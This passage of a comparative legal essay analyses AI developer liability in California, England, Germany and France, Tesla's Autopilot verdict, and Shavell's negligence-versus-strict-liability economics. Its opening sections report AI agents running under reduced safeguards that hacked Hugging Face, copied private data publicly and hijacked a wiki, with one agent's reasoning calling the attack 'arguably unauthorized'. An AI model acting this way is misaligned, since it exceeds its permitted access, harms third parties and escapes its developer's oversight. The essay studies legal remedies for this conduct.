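Suppose a company like Hugging Face spends $1 million investigating such an attack and restoring its systems, and loses another $2 million in profit because customers no longer trust it. It has no contract with OpenAI that settles who pays.

OpenAI would be the defendant. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a firm that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI might blame weaknesses in the victim's security, though that argument would be difficult to make if nobody had known about them.

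Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most such claims to depend on negligence. The evidence of carelessness looks strong here because OpenAI reduced the safeguards, received a warning in May and resumed testing in July. The lawyer Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. That doubt matters less for this attack, because better isolation and monitoring might well have stopped it.

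The victim's main problem in negligence is that its loss may be purely economic. In 2015 a gas storage facility near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses that lost customers as a result sued. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The rule against recovering pure economic loss is therefore settled, apart from exceptions for special relationships. It may not cover the victim's $1 million in restoration costs, since a court might regard corrupted files as damaged property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), however, the same court held that staff time spent dealing with unwanted emails was not damage to Intel's computers.

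California's hacking statute solves this problem by letting the owner of a computer system recover compensation, expressly including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But the defendant must have accessed the system "knowingly", or knowingly caused somebody or something else to access it. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness normally means deliberately avoiding the truth. In OpenAI's account, people failed to understand a warning, which sounds more like carelessness, although internal documents could show something worse.

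LASST also alleges that the agents acted knowingly. Their written reasoning gives this some support, since one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Courts attribute an employee's knowledge to a company, but an AI agent is not an employee. Section 1714.46 does not clearly help either, because it removes a defence and the claimant must still prove knowledge. No court has decided whether a program's reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge.

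A claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act faces a similar obstacle. The Act lets victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in, but only if the access was intentional. Mondaq points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

If a court accepted Porcaro's argument that such models are abnormally dangerous, the victim would not need to prove carelessness, but it would probably still have difficulty recovering its financial losses. In California, the victim can probably prove carelessness but may recover nothing by doing so, and the statutes that would allow it to recover its losses require knowledge or intent.

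### The same attack in England

Courts in England and the European Union generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. English law could therefore apply if software in California attacked a company whose offices and servers were in London.

Under English law, OpenAI would again be the defendant, and the victim would have to prove negligence. *Rylands v Fletcher* would not help the victim, because it protects interests in land. These answers are settled, although no English court has yet applied negligence to an escaped AI agent.

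English law limits recovery for financial loss as strictly as California's does. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the electricity cable to a Birmingham factory while it was melting metal. The factory's owner recovered the value of the spoiled metal and the lost profit on it, but nothing for four further melts that the power cut prevented, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

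On this reasoning, the London company would probably lose its claim for the $2 million in profit. The usual exception is for defendants who have assumed responsibility for the claimant's finances, and OpenAI had not. Damage to a few files would probably not change the result, because the customers left after losing trust in the company's security, not because files were missing.

The company might have a stronger claim for the $1 million, though this is arguable. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case about a hacker, the Court of Appeal held that altering the magnetic particles on a disk could damage the disk. If a civil court took the same view, the company could recover the cost of restoring altered data. It would probably still struggle to recover the rest of its bill, because reading or copying a file does not alter the disk. Many companies also rent their servers, so the damaged disk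 might belong to someone else.

Claims that do not require property damage raise the same difficulty as the California hacking statute. A company can sue for breach of confidence if somebody misuses its private data, but the Supreme Court held in *Vestergaard v Bestnet* (2013) that the defendant normally has to know the information is confidential. An English judge would then have to decide whether anything the agents recorded could count as OpenAI's knowledge, an untested question.

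### The same attack in Germany

According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site in May, so a German claim is not entirely hypothetical.

Germany has no strict liability statute for software, so a company in Munich would have to show that OpenAI was at fault. Section 823 of the Civil Code protects property and certain other rights against carelessness, but does not cover purely financial loss. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice held that a factory could not recover the profit it lost when a digger cut a power cable and stopped production. In 1964 the same court allowed a claim by a poultry farm after a power cut ruined the eggs in its incubators, because the eggs were property.

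German judges have disagreed about which of these cases data resembles. A court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that deleting data damages the storage medium, but a court in Konstanz refused in 1996 to treat data as property. As in England, the Karlsruhe argument works only if the agents altered stored data and the victim has rights in the disk.

German law offers the company another argument that English law does not. Judges treat an established and operating business as one of the "other rights" protected by section 823. A defendant infringes this right only if the interference is directed at the business itself. The digger's interference was not, because the cable might have supplied anyone. An intrusion into a company's own servers is much more direct. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a single unsolicited advertising email can infringe the right, since staff must spend time sorting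 it out.

If a court accepted this argument, the Munich company could claim the $1 million and any part of the $2 million that it could prove. OpenAI would reply that nobody at OpenAI had directed anything at the victim. The claim is arguable because the agents did select their target, but whether a choice made by software is enough has not been tested in court.

German law also compensates pure economic loss if the defendant broke a statute that protects the victim, or deliberately harmed the victim in an immoral way. The criminal provisions on spying on data and computer sabotage could qualify as protective statutes. However, both provisions and the rule on immoral harm require intent. Under German law, a person who recognises that harm is possible and accepts it acts with intent, even without wanting the harm. OpenAI would say that it had trusted its controls to hold, and carelessly trusting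 that nothing will happen does not count as intent.

### The same attack in France

A company in Paris would have the best claim. The French code's general rule on fault, now in articles 1240 and 1241, does not distinguish between property damage and purely financial loss. In 1970, in the French counterpart of the cable cases, the Court of Cassation allowed a factory to recover its losses after a bulldozer broke the gas pipe that supplied it.

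The company must still show that its loss was certain and followed directly from the fault. The $1 million should be easy to prove, because the company has invoices and payroll records. The $2 million is harder, since customers may have left for other reasons, but a French court can award part of the sum for the loss of a chance to keep them. The dispute is about evidence, because French law already accepts that financial loss can be compensated.

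The company might not have to prove fault either. A French court could treat OpenAI as the custodian of the agents and hold it liable for harm caused by a thing in its custody. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the court would not face the usual problem of dividing custody between developer and deployer. It is untested whether an agent without a body is a "thing". The company could try to avoid that question by arguing that the servers running the agents were the thing that caused the harm, but OpenAI would reply that the servers worked normally.

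The custody rule would make little difference on the facts that OpenAI admits, because a judge could well find fault in the decision to resume testing with reduced safeguards. The rule would matter if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution to isolate and watch the experiment and the same attack had happened anyway. The Paris company might then recover its losses, while a company in London or Munich would have no claim.

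### Why the European directive would not help

Although the 2024 Product Liability Directive does not require fault, it would almost certainly give the Munich and Paris companies no compensation, even if the attack had happened in 2027.

The directive's text limits compensation to individuals, and these victims are companies. The directive also applies only to products that somebody has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI had kept the main research model for internal use. A manufacturer has a complete defence if it proves that it never marketed the product or put it into service. "Putting into service" means supplying a product for its first use in the Union, which does not cover OpenAI's experiments with the model in its own research environment.

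The position of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers, is less clear. OpenAI admits that agents running on this model also took part and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A claimant might argue that the model was on the market. OpenAI would answer that the experiment used a version with fewer safeguards than the one it sold, so the marketed product did not cause the harm. No court has considered this question, and a business victim's claim would fail under either argument.

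The directive also would not help individual customers whose files the agents had only read or copied, because it does not cover breaches of privacy. Those customers would need another legal basis for a claim, even if a marketed product caused the breach.

### Fault or recoverable loss

The table applies each country's rules to the company that spent $1 million on its response and lost $2 million in profit. "Settled" means that a statute or an established line of cases answers the question. "Arguable" means that existing authority supports more than one answer, and "untested" means that no court has decided a similar case.

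| Question | California | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the defendant? | OpenAI (settled) | OpenAI (settled) | OpenAI (settled) | OpenAI (settled) |
| Must the victim prove fault? | Yes in negligence (settled); perhaps not if testing is abnormally dangerous (arguable) | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) | Perhaps not, if an agent is a "thing" (untested) |
| Does a business's financial loss count? | Not usually in negligence (settled); yes under the hacking statute | Not usually in negligence (settled) | Only if the attack infringed a protected right (arguable) | Yes (settled) |
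| What could it recover? | Response costs and perhaps profit, if OpenAI's knowledge can be shown (untested) | Perhaps the cost of restoring altered data (arguable) | Possibly both sums (arguable) | Both sums, as far as it can prove them (settled) |

The four systems differed more on which losses a claimant could recover than on fault. A claimant in any of them could try to show that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI's own account would help. But if all four courts found it careless, the Paris company could recover up to $3 million, while the London company might recover only the cost of repairing some files. The Munich company could recover any amount between those two, depending on how a judge classified the attack.

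Legal tradition does not explain this difference well, because Germany's general rule on financial loss caused by carelessness is closer to England's than to France's. If a legislature made AI developers strictly liable but did not change which losses can be compensated, the London company would be little better off.

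## Proof, procedure and damages

Two countries can apply the same liability rule to the same loss and still give the victim very different sums. Florida and Germany, for example, both make a manufacturer strictly liable if a defect in its product injures someone. But they differ in how a victim obtains evidence, who pays for the lawsuit and how much a court awards for a death. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash in Florida, illustrates all three differences.

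### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot controls steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone, and when he bent down to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Their case against Tesla led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

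The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the case went to trial only on strict liability. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had given drivers inadequate warnings and that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a limit on where Autopilot could operate, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator.

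In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

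The table shows how much Tesla would owe under the main arguments it and its supporters have made since the verdict. The figures come from Tesla's (2025) post-trial motion.

| Result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Florida's cap limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
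| The Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| Florida law allows no punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| As above, and the court also reduces the total harm to $69m | $23m | $0 | $23m |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The plaintiffs argue that the cap should be three times the whole $129 million, which would not reduce the $200 million. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023) effectively rules this out, because the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with only the defendant's share. Tesla is more cautious in its motion, conceding that *Coates* did not expressly interpret the cap. The two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement on the limit (Michigan Public, 2025). A reduction seems more likely than a complete victory for Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia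 have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

### Awards in Germany, France and England

The jury valued the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at a combined $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's third of that is about $19.5 million.

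In Germany, each parent would probably receive around €10,000 for grief. The legislature mentioned that figure when it introduced such payments in 2017, and the Federal Court of Justice accepted it as a guide in 2022. French courts award somewhat more, and the reference guide by Benoît Mornet, a judge at the Court of Cassation, suggests €20,000 to €30,000 for a parent who loses a child. In England, a statute fixes the bereavement payment, which has been £15,120 since 2020. Parents receive it only if the child was under 18 and unmarried, so Benavides Leon's parents would have received nothing for their grief.

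The gap is also wide for survivors. The Florida jury valued Angulo's harm at $70 million, more than the $54 million his lawyers had asked for. In 2020 an appeal court in Oldenburg gave one of Germany's highest awards for pain and suffering, €800,000, to a boy who lost both lower legs after a hospital failed to treat an infection in time. English judges use guidelines that go up to just under £500,000, for paralysis of all four limbs.

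These figures exclude medical care and lost earnings, for which European courts can award millions. European victims also depend less on damages to pay for treatment, because public insurance covers most of it. But Tesla describes the Florida compensation as purely non-economic, so medical bills do not explain the difference.

Under German law, Angulo could have claimed from the car keeper's insurer, up to the statutory limits, without proving anything about Autopilot. If he had also proved a defect, he could have claimed his whole loss from the manufacturer. Florida's rule limited Tesla's share of the compensation to 33%, so the rest depended on McGee's insurance and savings.

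German courts do not award punitive damages, and in 1992 the Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. The French Court of Cassation held in 2010 that foreign punitive damages are acceptable in principle unless they are disproportionate. Since 2025 French judges have also been able to fine a company up to five times its profit from a deliberate breach that harmed several people. Only the government or a public prosecutor can request the fine, which goes to a fund for group actions rather than to the victims. England allows "exemplary" damages in a few situations, including when a defendant calculated that its profit would exceed the compensation. This situation could include a developer that knowingly released a dangerous system because paying victims was cheaper than fixing it, but not one that was only careless.

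### How claimants obtain evidence

In American litigation, the parties exchange evidence before trial in a stage called discovery. Each side can question the other side's employees under oath and demand relevant documents and data, as long as the demands are proportionate to the case.

The *Benavides* plaintiffs wanted a recording of what the car's cameras had detected. The car had sent this data to Tesla's servers moments after the crash, but Tesla said that it did not have it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, a magistrate judge told Tesla in March 2024 to produce any such video that existed, and the parties were back in court in May. The plaintiffs later obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, who found the missing data within minutes. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a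 fatal crash* that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds.

The plaintiffs used the recording to argue that the car had detected the danger and given no warning, while Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay for the plaintiffs' efforts to retrieve it. The dispute may still have influenced the jury. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, said on a podcast that she thought the punitive damages were for a cover-up, although the judge had ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to those damages.

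Discovery depends heavily on the defendant's cooperation. In a suit over another fatal crash, Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test records in July 2025, after months of disputes (CleanTechnica (2025)). A Florida state judge penalised the company that October, partly because the format made the documents "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado (2025), *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

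A German claimant must allege specific facts and cannot ask for all of a developer's test records in the hope of finding something useful. The judge decides which evidence to take and can order a party to produce a particular document that one of the parties has mentioned, but a claimant may not know which documents exist. The 2024 Product Liability Directive will make it easier for claimants to obtain evidence in defective product claims, but not in ordinary fault claims.

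If only the defendant can know what happened inside its business, German courts require it to give a detailed account, or they treat the claimant's version as true. The Federal Court of Justice applied this rule in 2020 in a case about Volkswagen software that cheated emissions tests. The buyer could not know which executives had approved the software, and Volkswagen did not explain, so the court accepted that senior managers had known about it. A claimant could make the same argument against an AI developer that refused to describe its testing.

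England is between the two systems. Each party must normally disclose the documents it relies on and those that damage its case, far more than a German court would usually require. But the parties do not question each other's employees under oath before trial, and a judge decides almost every injury claim without a jury.

### Proving what an opaque system did

Documents are less useful if nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. American judges may then let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, much as they let juries infer carelessness. In *Cassisi v Maytag* (1981), a fire that apparently started in a clothes dryer destroyed much of the evidence. A Florida appeal court held that if a product malfunctions in normal use, a jury may infer that it was defective when the manufacturer sold it. A family whose cleaning robot suddenly struck a child could use the same argument.

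The jury does not have to accept the inference, and the claimant still has the burden of proof. In November 2026 a Florida appeal court ordered a new trial in a motorcycle accident case because the trial judge had told jurors they could infer negligence unless the rider disproved it (Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*). English judges can also draw similar inferences without shifting the burden of proof.

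German judges sometimes shift the burden of proof, as in the 1968 case about a contaminated vaccine. A similar rule in the Civil Code presumes an error in medical treatment if the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control. A patient might rely on it if a hospital's AI-controlled infusion pump gave the wrong dose, although the hospital would reply that nobody can fully control such a system. Reversing the burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the defendant then loses.

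But German claimants need this help more than American or English ones. In England and the United States, a claimant usually wins by showing that their version is more likely than not. A German claimant must convince the judge that their version is true, leaving no reasonable doubt but not necessarily ruling out every other possibility. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that faulty software caused an injury, the claimant should win in London but would probably lose in Munich, unless a special rule applied.

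Continental courts also rely on court-appointed experts. A French claimant with a legitimate reason to secure evidence can ask for one before suing. With a neutral expert, the victim does not have to hire a specialist to argue against the developer's. However, the outcome may depend on one person, and few people understand frontier AI systems without having worked for the companies that build them.

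If experts cannot determine what caused the harm, French judges can rely on circumstantial evidence that is serious, specific and consistent. They did this for some patients who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, although medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The EU Court of Justice allowed this approach in 2017, provided that judges do not presume causation automatically. Victims of an opaque AI system could similarly point to the timing of a failure, the absence of other causes and similar failures elsewhere.

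### Who pays for the lawsuit

American claimants usually hire a lawyer for a contingency fee, often a third or more of what they recover. If they lose, they normally owe their lawyer no fee and do not have to pay the defendant's lawyers. This lets an injured person with no savings sue Tesla, but it also makes lawyers selective, because a suit that needs several years and a team of software experts is a poor investment if the likely damages are $50,000.

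In Germany the loser pays both sides' costs, according to a statutory scale. A claimant who sues for €1 million and loses in the first court would owe roughly €50,000, plus the expert's fees. The scale makes the risk predictable, and many Germans have legal-costs insurance. But German law allows contingency fees only in limited circumstances. French lawyers can charge a bonus for winning but cannot work for a share of the award alone.

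In England too, the loser usually pays the winner's costs, but since 2013 personal injury claimants who lose have generally not had to. Their lawyers can agree to charge a fee only if the claim succeeds, and the extra fee for success is limited to a quarter of certain damages. For an injured person, English funding is therefore closer to the American system than the German one. A business suing over a cyberattack does not have this protection against costs.

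### Collective actions in Europe

Many AI failures will cause each victim a loss too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose an update to a household agent deletes the photographs of 40,000 customers, and each would have to pay €60 to recover them. The losses total €2.4 million, but hardly anyone would go to court over €60.

An American lawyer could bring a class action, in which one customer represents everyone who does not opt out. Judges rarely allow class actions for personal injuries, because each victim's case differs. Class actions for consumer claims can also fail. In October 2026, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a federal appeals court had dismantled one that accused Tesla of misleading buyers about self-driving.

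The European Union's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every member state to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue for compensation on behalf of many consumers. The claim must concern one of the EU laws listed in an annex, which include the product liability rules and the AI Act. A consumer association could therefore sue over the 40,000 photograph collections. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. It creates no new right to damages, so it would not help people whose financial losses the underlying law does not compensate.

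States can choose whether consumers must join an action or are included unless they opt out. The Dutch system generally includes residents automatically, while German consumers must register. Fewer people will probably take part over a loss of €60 if they have to register. Germany also caps an outside funder's share at 10% of the award, so funders may prefer to support cases elsewhere. England has opt-out actions only for breaches of competition law. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claimant had not shown what loss each user had suffered.

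### How often large American awards survive

The main objection to this comparison is that *Benavides* is unusual. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that in 2005 state courts awarded punitive damages in only 5% of the civil trials that plaintiffs won, with a median award of $64,000. Before the Florida verdict, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. It has continued to settle. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes a confidential settlement over the death of a driver who hit a fire engine in California.

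Large awards also take years to collect. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* concerns a lawsuit filed in April 2021, two years after the crash. The trial took place four years later, and the appeal is still pending.

Judges often reduce the largest sums. In 2021 a jury awarded $137 million to a Black former worker at Tesla's factory in California who had suffered racial harassment. The judge cut this to $15 million the next year (Proskauer, 2022). The worker refused the lower figure, and a second jury awarded about $3.2 million. Judges apply the same constitutional limits to punitive damages in harassment and product liability cases.

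These points justify caution about the $243 million, but American awards are still larger than European ones. Even if Tesla paid only the $23 million in the table, that would be far more than a German court would award for the same grief and suffering. Settlements do not show that liability is low, because a company that fears a jury will pay more to settle.

### Expected liability

A developer deciding how much risk to accept should consider the average cost of an accident, not just the largest verdict. For each injured person, this is:

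**expected liability = chance of a claim × chance that it succeeds × average award**

A settlement counts as a successful claim, and the amount paid counts as the award. Nobody has reliable figures for AI, so the following ones are invented to show how the three factors interact.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim against the developer | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that it succeeds | 30% | 50% |
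| Average award | $10 million | $1 million |
| Expected liability per victim | $600,000 | $250,000 |

In this example, the American developer has the higher expected liability, although its victims sue less often and usually lose. If settlements and appeals reduced the average American award to $3 million, the American developer's expected liability would fall to $180,000, below the German figure. The comparison therefore depends on how far judges reduce awards and how many injured people find a lawyer.

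The same reasoning applies to settlement. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). If Tesla had expected to pay $243 million after losing, refusing would have saved money on average only if its chance of losing was below about 25%. If it had expected judges to cut the total to $85 million, it could have refused with a chance of losing of up to about 70%. (This ignores legal costs and the effect on other cases.)

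Replacing negligence with strict liability mainly raises the chance that a claim succeeds. It may also encourage more people to sue, but it does not change how a court values a death. If a new statute raised a German claim's chance of success from 50% to 70%, expected liability would rise from $250,000 to $350,000. This would still be well below the $600,000 in the American example, even if the American victims had to prove negligence.

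## Which rule gives developers reason to take care

The more a developer expects to pay for accidents, the more reason it has to prevent them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators relied on this argument in September 2026 when they called for liability for attacks by AI agents. The liability rule also matters, because a developer that takes enough care isn't liable under negligence, while under strict liability care makes accidents less frequent but the developer is still liable for those that happen.

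The economist Steven Shavell worked out many of the consequences of this difference. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules only by the incentives they create, leaving aside fairness, legal costs and who can best bear a risk.

### Three levels of care

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that might cause an accident costing strangers $100 million. The developer can take no care, moderate care or high care. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Shavell. Those in the negligence column apply if courts require moderate care.

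| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Moderate | $3m | 5% | $5m | $8m | $8m | $3m |
| High | $8m | 3% | $3m | $11m | $11m | $8m |

If x is the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm, the total cost to society is:

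**x + p(x)h**

Moderate care has the lowest total cost, $8 million. High care would cost another $5 million and prevent only $2 million more in expected harm, so the Hand formula would not require it.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the care and the harm. Its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, it also chooses moderate care, because it expects to pay $10 million if it takes no care but only $3 million if it takes moderate care, when it owes the victims nothing. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits this result to the economist John Prather Brown, who published it in 1973.

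Courts need much more information to apply negligence correctly than to apply strict liability, because they must know what each precaution costs and how far it reduces the risk, rather than only measure the harm. If a court mistakenly accepted no care as reasonable, the developer would take none. If the court demanded high care, the developer would expect to pay $8 million whether it complied or took moderate care and compensated the victims.

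### Whether to release the system at all

Suppose the release is worth $6 million to the developer, before the costs of care and accidents, and benefits nobody else. Even with moderate care, it costs society $8 million ($3 million for care and $5 million in expected harm), so it should not go ahead. Under strict liability, the developer would pay both costs and lose $2 million, so it cancels the release. Under negligence, it pays only for care and makes $3 million, so it releases the system and leaves the victims to bear the expected harm.

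This is a problem of activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does rather than how carefully they do it. In Shavell's example, a careful driver owes nothing under negligence and so may drive on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Similarly, if careful taxi firms do not pay for accidents, their fares are too low and people take too many rides. Fleets of delivery robots would grow too large for the same reason.

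Shavell thinks courts leave activity levels out of the negligence standard because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. This explanation is convincing for the number of robots on the streets, but less so for a single decision to release a system. Cancelling the release in the example would cost the developer $3 million in profit and prevent $5 million of expected harm. A court applying the Hand formula could therefore find that the release itself was careless. But American courts have rarely accepted that a company should not have sold a type of product at all, so developers have little reason to expect such a ruling.

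The comparison also changes if users gain another $5 million beyond what they pay. The release is then worth $11 million to society and costs $8 million, but the developer still receives only $6 million. Strict liability stops a release that should go ahead, while negligence allows it. Ramakrishnan's objection about medical chatbots has the same structure. The argument from activity levels therefore supports strict liability mainly where the developer collects most of its system's value.

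### Care that a court cannot assess

A court can check whether a developer tested its system or installed a filter, but it is much harder to judge whether the developer did enough alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose $1 million of such research, on top of moderate care, would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 3% and save society $2 million in expected harm.

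Under strict liability, the developer pays for the research because it reduces the developer's expected payments by $2 million. Under negligence, a developer that has taken moderate care owes nothing, so the research would only add to its costs. In 1980, Shavell made this point about research into safety technology, and it applies to anything that courts leave out of the standard of care.

A claimant's lawyers might obtain the research budget through discovery, but a judge could not tell from it whether the money went to promising projects or how much more spending would have been worthwhile. Developers have commercial reasons to do some of this research, since customers prefer a system that follows instructions. Strict liability therefore matters most for research that protects third parties without making the product more attractive to customers.

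In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, regards this as a major advantage of strict liability. He was answering an article by Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung. According to Weil, they accept that negligence would only require developers to adopt well-established safety practices. That is a serious weakness in a field where nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

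### Developers that cannot pay

So far the developer has been able to pay the full $100 million. If it has only $40 million, an accident bankrupts it and the victims bear the remaining $60 million of the loss. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

Under strict liability, this developer expects to pay $4 million if it takes no care, which is a 10% chance of losing $40 million. Moderate care would cost it $5 million, which is $3 million for the care plus a 5% chance of losing $40 million, so it takes no care. Under negligence, taking no care also costs $4 million, but moderate care costs only $3 million, so the developer takes moderate care. The outcomes differ because moderate care removes the whole expected payment under negligence but only half of it under strict liability.

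This advantage exists only when the developer has between $30 million and $60 million in assets. With less, it would take no care under either rule, and with more, it would take moderate care under both. Limited assets also weaken strict liability's control over activity levels. The developer with $40 million would make an expected profit of $2 million by releasing the $6 million system without any care, while exposing other people to $10 million of expected harm.

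A legislature could require insurance. If insurers can observe how careful a developer is, they might charge a premium of $10 million without care and $5 million with moderate care. The developer would then spend $3 million on care to save $5 million in premiums. But if insurers cannot observe care, they will charge the same premium regardless. Compulsory insurance may then reduce care further, as Shavell points out, because the insured developer no longer risks even its own $40 million.

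Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on a Californian policy paper, Weil and Arnold argue that insurance alone probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause others. A company that isn't liable to victims has little reason to insure against their claims.

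Shavell discusses several other remedies. A court or legislature could make a richer firm liable as well, such as the supplier of the model that a start-up has adapted, giving that firm reason to check what its customers do. The government could instead tax the developer on the expected harm. A firm with $40 million could pay a tax of $5 million or $10 million, although it could never pay for the accident. But the tax authority would have to estimate the risk in advance, and regulators who set safety rules face the same difficulty. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) nevertheless favours safety regulation, because an AI system that develops in unintended ways could cause more harm than the people behind it can pay for, which would undermine liability as a deterrent.

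### Claims that fail

Now suppose the developer can pay in full, but victims win only 80% of claims under strict liability. Under negligence, they win only 25% of claims against careless developers, because carelessness is hard to prove.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million without care and $7 million with moderate care, so it takes moderate care. Under negligence, it expects to pay $2.5 million without care and $3 million with moderate care, so it takes no care. A developer with few assets does the reverse, taking care under negligence but not under strict liability.

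Both results follow from the developer's expected payment per accident, which is the chance that a claim succeeds multiplied by the amount the developer can pay. In this example, the developer takes moderate care if the expected payment exceeds $30 million under negligence or $60 million under strict liability. Negligence therefore requires a smaller expected payment to induce moderate care, but difficulties of proof can reduce that payment by much more than the difference between the two thresholds.

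A modest change in procedure could make a negligence rule effective. If better disclosure or a presumption of carelessness raised the success rate of claims from 25% to 35%, the developer would take moderate care. Under strict liability, the developer would take no care if a statute required proof of a defect and fewer than 60% of victims could provide it.

Shavell proposes increasing the damages in successful claims to make up for deserving claims that fail. If only a fraction q of deserving claims succeed, the court should multiply the damages by 1/q. In this example, damages would be $125 million under strict liability and $400 million under negligence. Economists regard this as one of the better justifications for punitive damages. But a developer worth $100 million can't pay $400 million, so larger damages help only against defendants rich enough to pay them. A developer with $40 million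 would take care under negligence only if careless developers lost more than 75% of claims, whatever the size of the award.

Courts can also make mistakes in the victim's favour. Under a negligence rule, a developer that is unsure how much care a judge will require may take more than is worthwhile, because a little extra care could free it from liability entirely.

### Victims, customers and other firms

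Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too. For example, a company can install security updates that would keep out a rogue AI agent. If the agent's developer had to pay for every break-in, the company would have less reason to install the updates. Under negligence, the company bears the loss if the developer was careful, so the company has reason to protect itself. Strict liability can create much the same incentive if courts deny compensation to careless victims under the defence of contributory negligence.

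This defence does not solve the problem of activity levels. Developers would run the right number of agents only if they bore the whole loss, but potential victims would make the right decisions about exposing themselves only if they bore it instead. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm can achieve both. He concluded that strict liability is preferable where limiting the injurer's activity is more important than limiting the victim's, which may explain why courts apply it to explosives and wild animals. People living near a blasting site are only going about their lives, as are pedestrians who share a pavement with delivery robots.

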